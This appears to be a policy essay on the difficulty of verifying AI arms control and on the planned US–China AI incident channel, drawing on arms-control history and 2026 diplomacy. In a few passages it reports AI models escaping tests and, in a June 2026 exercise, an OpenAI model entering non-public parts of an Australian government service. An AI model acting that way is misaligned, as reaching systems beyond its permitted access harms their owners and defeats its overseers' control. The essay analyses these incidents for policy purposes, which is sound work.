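Other agreements succeeded when states could check them without revealing much. The great powers limited battleships in 1922 and 1930 because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see it. They could not agree on aircraft, since the same factories and airfields served civilian and military aviation.

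The United States and the Soviet Union reached a compromise in the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators had first proposed inspections at any place and time, then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed much narrower access. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz describe another device, which measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked the same from outside.

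### Why AI is hard to verify

Fujimoto and Benz note that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, such as neutron detector readings, but researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet give conclusive evidence of what a model will do.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) offer a more general explanation, based on 24 military technologies. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy rely on it. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and the more widely the technology is used, the more secrets that access exposes.

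Nuclear technology has only one of these problems. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check which it is doing. But they learn little about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries, and many governments have let them in.

Space technology came to have both. American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons from the late 1970s, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. Inspections might have settled such arguments, but the Reagan administration decided they would reveal too much about American satellites, and the talks failed.

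In a 2025 chapter in Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same "dead zone" for arms control. Software that plans a company's deliveries could also help plan an army's supplies. To tell which use it serves, an inspector might need to see the code and training data, which could expose both trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to cover the most capable AI models.

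#### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose deliberately making military AI look different from civilian AI. The superpowers once created a similar difference unintentionally. By the 1970s they kept their long-range missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack but still launched space rockets from above ground, so outsiders could easily tell the two apart.

A "cartel" of leading states and AI companies would set rules that others must follow to get access to its technology. Its members might put a digital mark in every military system, run such systems on special chips or separate networks, and require them to record their decisions in a form people can follow. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of a market. The American chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because staying out could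 have cost companies $600 million a year.

The plan has a serious gap, because a cheating government would leave the mark off its systems. Auditors could look for unmarked systems, but they would need the kind of access that the cartel is supposed to make unnecessary. The Pentagon's hurry to adopt new commercial models also works against the plan, because it makes military AI look more like civilian AI.

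Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would work only if nobody could gain a large or lasting advantage by cheating. They also expect AI breakthroughs to be fairly public because companies lead the research. But Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the cryptography findings in December 2026, so it would be risky to rely on companies to make their breakthroughs public.

#### Checking chips instead of models

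Some researchers would avoid the problem by checking hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that outsiders could detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips. That is about 13 times the threshold in America's November chip rule. Nobody has established how small a facility would have to be to escape notice, especially if its owner tried to hide it. The paper also does not settle how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what they should do about a violation.

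*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world without relying on a processor that both sides would have to trust. This could ease the trade-off, because inspectors would not have to examine every machine. The method would not help with data centres the inspectors don't know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification methods, including some for finding covert projects.

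Informers could help find secret projects too. The United States learned about much of Iraq's hidden weapons work only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Scher and colleagues cite American laws that gave residence to defectors and visas to former Soviet scientists. Their draft treaty would create an international agency whose staff would face criminal penalties for leaking secrets. In theory, an impartial inspector removes the trade-off by reporting only whether a state has complied. But spies had joined an international inspection team in Iraq, and Beijing or Washington could fear the same.

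### Whether more information always helps

Kreps considers the ambiguous years before AGI the most dangerous part of the race. She compares them with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She wants both faster development and moderate openness. Companies and governments would reveal test results, the scale of training and the computing power used, but could keep their code and data private.

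Kreps also hopes that AGI itself would reduce misunderstanding. It could forecast how a rival would react to a blockade, for example, and if both sides used similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences. She acknowledges that a flawed forecast could mislead everyone who relied on it, and that a state may be at a disadvantage if it is more open than its rival.

She expects AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would mean a long period of ambiguity. But Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expects AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do, and there is less reason to hurry.

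Delaney accepts the more serious objection, that openness can confirm a rival's fears. In October 1961 the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how much stronger American nuclear forces were than Soviet ones. This corrected the myth of the missile gap. Some historians think it also helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to place missiles in Cuba the following year.

In the earlier model of a power shift, whether openness helps depends on how likely the declining state already thinks the shift is. That state attacked once it thought the shift was more than two-thirds likely. Suppose it correctly puts the chance at 50 percent. Without more information, it waits. With complete openness, it learns in half of all cases that the shift is coming and attacks, so the chance of war rises from zero to 50 percent.

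Now suppose the state correctly puts the chance of a shift at 80 percent. It will attack if it learns nothing more, but with complete openness it will discover in 20 percent of cases that no shift is coming and keep the peace. If the state has overestimated the chance and it is really only 30 percent, openness prevents the war in 70 percent of cases. Information is most useful when a government is already frightened enough to attack, particularly if its fear is mistaken, and most dangerous when uncertainty is holding the government back.

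*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. If states are certain that superintelligence is possible and don't fear a catastrophe enough, the trailing state becomes desperate and the leading state becomes confident. Moderate uncertainty makes both more willing to pause, because there may be no superintelligence to race for.

Other models suggest that the size of the gap matters. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart and more when they discover they are close. In *Racing to the precipice*, more information about competitors increases the danger because teams take more risks with safety. These models concern how carefully competitors develop a technology, so they leave out the possibility that a state far behind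 might attack instead. People who are losing also may not slow down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices, though the players were individuals in a game, not governments.

Knowing how far apart they are technologically can also help states make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous technology. When the prize is large, the pact prevents a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. Two governments that don't know the gap can't tell whether such a pact would hold.

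Kreps is right that ambiguity lets fear grow. But Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would also raise fears that the balance of power was shifting, and openness cannot remove those fears if the shift is real.

### Which facts are worth sharing

A fact that calms one kind of escalation may do nothing for the other.

| Fact | Effect on escalation over AI | Effect on escalation through AI |
|---|---|---|
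| The leader's true advantage | Calms a rival that overestimated it, but may alarm one that underestimated it | Little |
| Good evidence that nuclear forces would survive an AI-assisted attack | Calms, because falling behind is less dangerous | Calms, because leaders have time to check a warning |
| Where data centres are and how their owners protect them | May make an attack easier | Little |
| When a person must approve an attack | Little | Helps a rival tell an order from a malfunction |
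| Records of what a faulty system did | Little | Calms, if the rival believes them |

The information in the second row is the most valuable but also the hardest to provide. A state can describe its own AI, but it can't easily prove that it has no secret way to find submarines. The threatened state may have to reassure itself by testing and protecting its own forces.

The last two rows look more practical. Neither requires a government to disclose its best models, and a general rule about human approval need not reveal the plans for any particular weapon. Records of a failure are more sensitive because they may show an enemy how to cause another. A government could remove some technical details, but it would have to leave enough for the other side to check the account.

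Evidence also has to be hard to fake. The suspicious government's estimate of the probability of an attack has risen to 82 percent, and its rival says that the event was a malfunction. Nearly every guilty government would say the same. If innocent governments always deny an attack and guilty ones do so 95 percent of the time, the denial lowers the estimate only to 81 percent. If the rival instead provides detailed records that an innocent government could produce 80 percent of the time and a guilty one could forge 10 percent of the time, the estimate falls to 36 percent.

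This bears on a disagreement about how much trust is needed for the AI incident channel that Beijing and Washington agreed to set up in September (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, who expects substance only after the two sides build mutual trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says they need only accept that they share vulnerabilities. The example supports Sun, because the records changed the suspicious government's mind about the event without changing its opinion of its rival. Low trust still limits how much the records can reassure, though. They would have lowered the trusting government's estimate of the chance that it was under attack from 15 percent to about 2 percent, but the suspicious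 government's estimate would still be more than one in three.

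## Warning channels and agreements between Washington and Beijing

The planned incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals' conduct easier to interpret without limiting their arms. Arms control limits the weapons themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union signed examples of both in Moscow in May 1972. The Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for how their navies behaved near each other without limiting their fleets. Two agreements signed the next day capped their missile defences and froze the number of their long-range missile launchers.

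Confidence-building measures are easier to agree on because neither side gives up a weapon or lets inspectors in, but they achieve less. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) points out that the new US–China arrangements include no means of enforcement and would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them. Lonergan suggests judging the arrangements by whether they reduce secrecy and the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation.

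### Hotlines and unanswered calls

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a letter between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take half a day to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to link the two capitals by teleprinter, choosing written messages over telephone calls because hurried interpreters might make mistakes. They first used this hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

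The hotline helped explain incidents but did not prevent them. The Incidents at Sea Agreement went further by banning mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and naval officers met every year to discuss complaints. Serious incidents became less common, though Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

For military AI, Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* similarly distinguishes "governance" measures that make a crisis less likely from "preparedness" measures that limit the harm if one occurs. The AI incident channel is mainly a preparedness measure.

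Washington and Beijing have a leaders' hotline and a Defense Telephone Link, but neither has worked well in a crisis. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Calls also went unanswered in 2001, when an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days. China also did not use the defence line when Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 or when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Even in calm periods, a call on that line requires 48 hours' notice.

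The main problem with hotlines has been reluctance to answer, which faster equipment would not have solved. A government may refuse to answer to show its anger, and officials may not want to speak before their leaders have agreed on a position. An article on the website China-US Focus cites this poor record when it calls an AI incident hotline "of questionable value".

### The statements of 2024 and 2026

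The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this their only concrete understanding on AI before the new round of talks. The understanding did not mention early warning, targeting or conventional weapons.

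The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat them partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States treated them as specialist work on risk. China suspended climate talks in 2022 in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. If Beijing sees the new AI channel in the same way, it may suspend it during a crisis, when the two countries would need it.

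After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would start a new AI dialogue. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the talks left out chip controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned only that the two sides had discussed AI.

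Within a week, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel. China's foreign ministry also said the two governments had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their armed forces, according to ABC News. The Chinese statement gave few details, and the memorandum had yet to be signed.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI.

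The September wordings in the table come from the White House and China's State Council, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue, September | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
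| Human control, November | No "major military operation" without "a human being involved" | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Status of the November wording | An agreement, by Bessent's account | Something Xi said both countries should ensure |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text does not use it. The difference is probably harmless as long as everyone treats the terms as synonyms, but an official who took "super intelligence" literally might decide that an ordinary chatbot's mistake did not qualify for an alert.

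The November difference is more serious, because a person who approves every target a computer suggests, with no time to check any, is involved but hardly in control. Bessent also described the understanding in more than one way, saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Some warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Putting AI in control of such a gun would break the broader rule but probably not the narrower one.

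*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Even the broader version of it would not have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese ship in spring 2026, because people were involved at every stage.

Vague wording can make an agreement possible. Liu, in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, calls the result of the May summit "a mutually useful ambiguity" because both governments claimed stability but meant different things by it. Such ambiguity is less useful in a crisis. If an American drone sank a Chinese patrol boat without human approval, Beijing might accuse Washington of breaking its promise, and Washington might sincerely reply that the attack was not a major operation.

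### Whether the channel is working

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public report that the dialogue due in November has taken place or that either government has sent an alert. Officials may have met privately, or they may count the Shenzhen summit, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, as the November meeting. In mid-November, official statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

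Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They also have to settle tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce there, which may leave little time for AI.

A warning channel doesn't restrict what American companies can build, so Trump's dislike of regulation may be less of an obstacle to one than it seems. This may be why his administration proposed one. In September he said he was reluctant to add safeguards that could cause the United States to lose its lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting he rejected global AI regulation, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

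### What a usable channel must specify

The two governments first need to agree on which events should trigger a message. Elmgren and Koh of IAPS define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This would cover an AI-driven attack on hospitals in several countries. It might not cover a model that quietly copies files from a Chinese naval supplier, since nobody is in physical danger, but Beijing could easily mistake that for espionage. The agreement should therefore also cover any event that the other government could reasonably mistake for a deliberate hostile act.

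If the trigger for sending a warning is broad, the two sides could send too many messages or argue about which incidents qualify. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore want to report a flood of AI-written criticism of the party, which Washington would probably refuse to treat as an incident. An agreed list of examples would help. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue to write shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They base this proposal on the two countries' existing military talks on safety at sea.

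The next choice is who sends and answers the messages. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies, because military contacts are more likely to break down in a political dispute. For the United States, they suggest the State Department with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models with the leading laboratories. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator. Civilian agencies make sense for an accident at a company, but diplomats may be among the last to learn about a military accident, so each side would also need a duty officer who could reach the commander concerned.

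How quickly a warning arrives depends mostly on what happens before anyone sends it. Suppose a company takes 12 hours to notice that its model has escaped a test and 6 to tell its government, officials take 4 to check the account, and delivery takes 2. Instant delivery would cut the 24-hour total by 2 hours, while halving the time the company takes to notice would cut it by 6. In one of the 2026 cases, the firm running the tests took more than two months to tell the AI companies. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting systems in both countries are underdeveloped, but argue that waiting for them to mature could take too long.

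An alert should include evidence the recipient can check against its own records, such as the time of an intrusion, the addresses the intruder used and the files it changed. The sender should also state what it does not yet know, so that a later correction does not look like proof of a lie.

Finally, the two sides need rules on what the recipient may do with an alert. A government will hesitate to report a fault if its rival can use the report to attack the same system, embarrass the government in public or demand concessions. Elmgren and Koh would keep the channel voluntary, limit it to technical facts and exclude disputes over who was responsible. That last limit needs an exception for admissions, because a message such as "this was our model, and it was an accident" is useful only if the sender accepts responsibility.

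A channel can also make silence look more suspicious. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. It expects its rival to report 70 percent of accidents and to disguise 10 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents. A report of an accident would lower its estimate to about 3 percent, but the absence of one would raise it to 43 percent. A rival that had not yet noticed its own accident would therefore look guiltier than it would have without a channel. Both sides should be able to ask questions quickly as well as send warnings, and should accept "we don't know yet" as a first answer.

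### Two test cases

In the case of the Chinese ship, American commanders did not know at first that the chatbot was wrong, so they had no accident to report. They could have asked Beijing what the ship was carrying, but they might not have believed the answer, just as Washington did not believe China's denials about the *Yinhe* in 1993.

A channel would have been more useful if the Americans had boarded the ship. Washington could have said within minutes that it had acted on a false report and was withdrawing its forces. Proving this would have been harder, because the chatbot had drawn on secret signals intelligence, much of which the Americans would have had to remove from any record they shared. The military memorandum might be the better route for such a message, if both sides sign it and it connects commanders who can stop an operation.

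The channel is better suited to the break-ins during model tests. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, so its officials had little reason to suspect an attack. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing could have learned from an alert which system the model had entered, when, what it had copied and whether it was still running.

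Chinese engineers could then have compared the message with their own server records. A match would have confirmed the American account of what happened, but not that the break-in was unintended, since a spy agency could also describe its own operation accurately and call it an accident. OpenAI's test instructions and a full record of the model's actions would be better evidence of intent. The company might object that sharing them would expose trade secrets, so the two governments should agree beforehand on which parts it could withhold.

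### Why a channel does little about preventive attack

An incident channel can correct a false belief about something that has just happened, but it does not address the commitment problem behind a preventive attack, because an incident report would not bind the stronger state to restraint later.

The two governments have also kept the channel separate from much of the rivalry that could lead to such an attack. They left chip controls out of the September talks on the channel, and Washington tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. After the meeting, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The channel does not address these disputes, though leaving them out probably made it easier to agree on.

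A state planning sabotage has no reason to announce it, and could use the channel to pass off an attack as a malfunction. If an American data centre failed without explanation, Washington could ask Beijing whether it was responsible, but a denial would mean little. The wider dialogue might help more. Bessent expects the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, which could ease exaggerated fears about the other side's AI, but not well-founded ones.

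### Reassurance without restraint

Critics worry that talks like these reassure governments without making them behave more safely. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants an agreement that constrains China's AI development and modestly limits American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat talks on reducing risk as an arms control negotiation. It contrasts McGuire's approach with that of Paul Triolo, an industry analyst who hopes the talks could create a mechanism for managing crises and defining red lines.

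Reassurance could increase the danger if it made governments careless. Suppose two armed forces have 10 serious AI accidents a year, and each accident has a 2 percent chance of starting a clash, for an average of 0.2 clashes a year. A channel that halved that chance would reduce the average to 0.1. But if commanders then felt safe enough to deploy less reliable systems and accidents rose to 30 a year, the average would be 0.3. Chinese strategists have long objected to crisis hotlines on similar grounds, arguing that hotlines make it safer for American forces to patrol near China's coast.

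There is no evidence yet that an AI channel would have this effect. The Pentagon adopted its policy of speed months before Bessent proposed the channel, so it evidently didn't need the reassurance. Limits on AI development would restrain both sides more, but they would be very hard to verify. For now, the realistic alternative to a modest channel is probably to have none.

Regular contact would make even a modest channel more useful. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before a crisis. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, also has a project, CATALINK, to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflicts or keeping them from escalating. Such a system could be valuable if a cyberattack disabled the ordinary lines, though a government could still choose not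 to answer.

Unofficial talks have lasted longer than the official ones. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University have met regularly in neutral countries for about five years, through two American administrations and a pandemic, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. A Tsinghua expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina considers a broad agreement unrealistic and recommends narrower work, such as joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. Without putting a real ship or network at risk, officials could discover in an exercise that nobody on the other side answers calls at night, or that the two governments translate "incident" differently.

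The governments could also agree on rules of conduct, as the American and Soviet navies did in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of how the two countries might approach acceptable uses of AI in national security. The most useful rules would be ones whose violation the other side could see. The 1972 agreement needed no inspectors, because a crew could see whether a ship was pointing its guns at them. A promise to keep a human involved in military decisions is much harder to check, because a strike an officer approved looks the same from outside as one a machine launched alone. A ban on sending AI agents into each other's nuclear command networks would be easier to monitor, because the victim could at least search its own computers for intruders.
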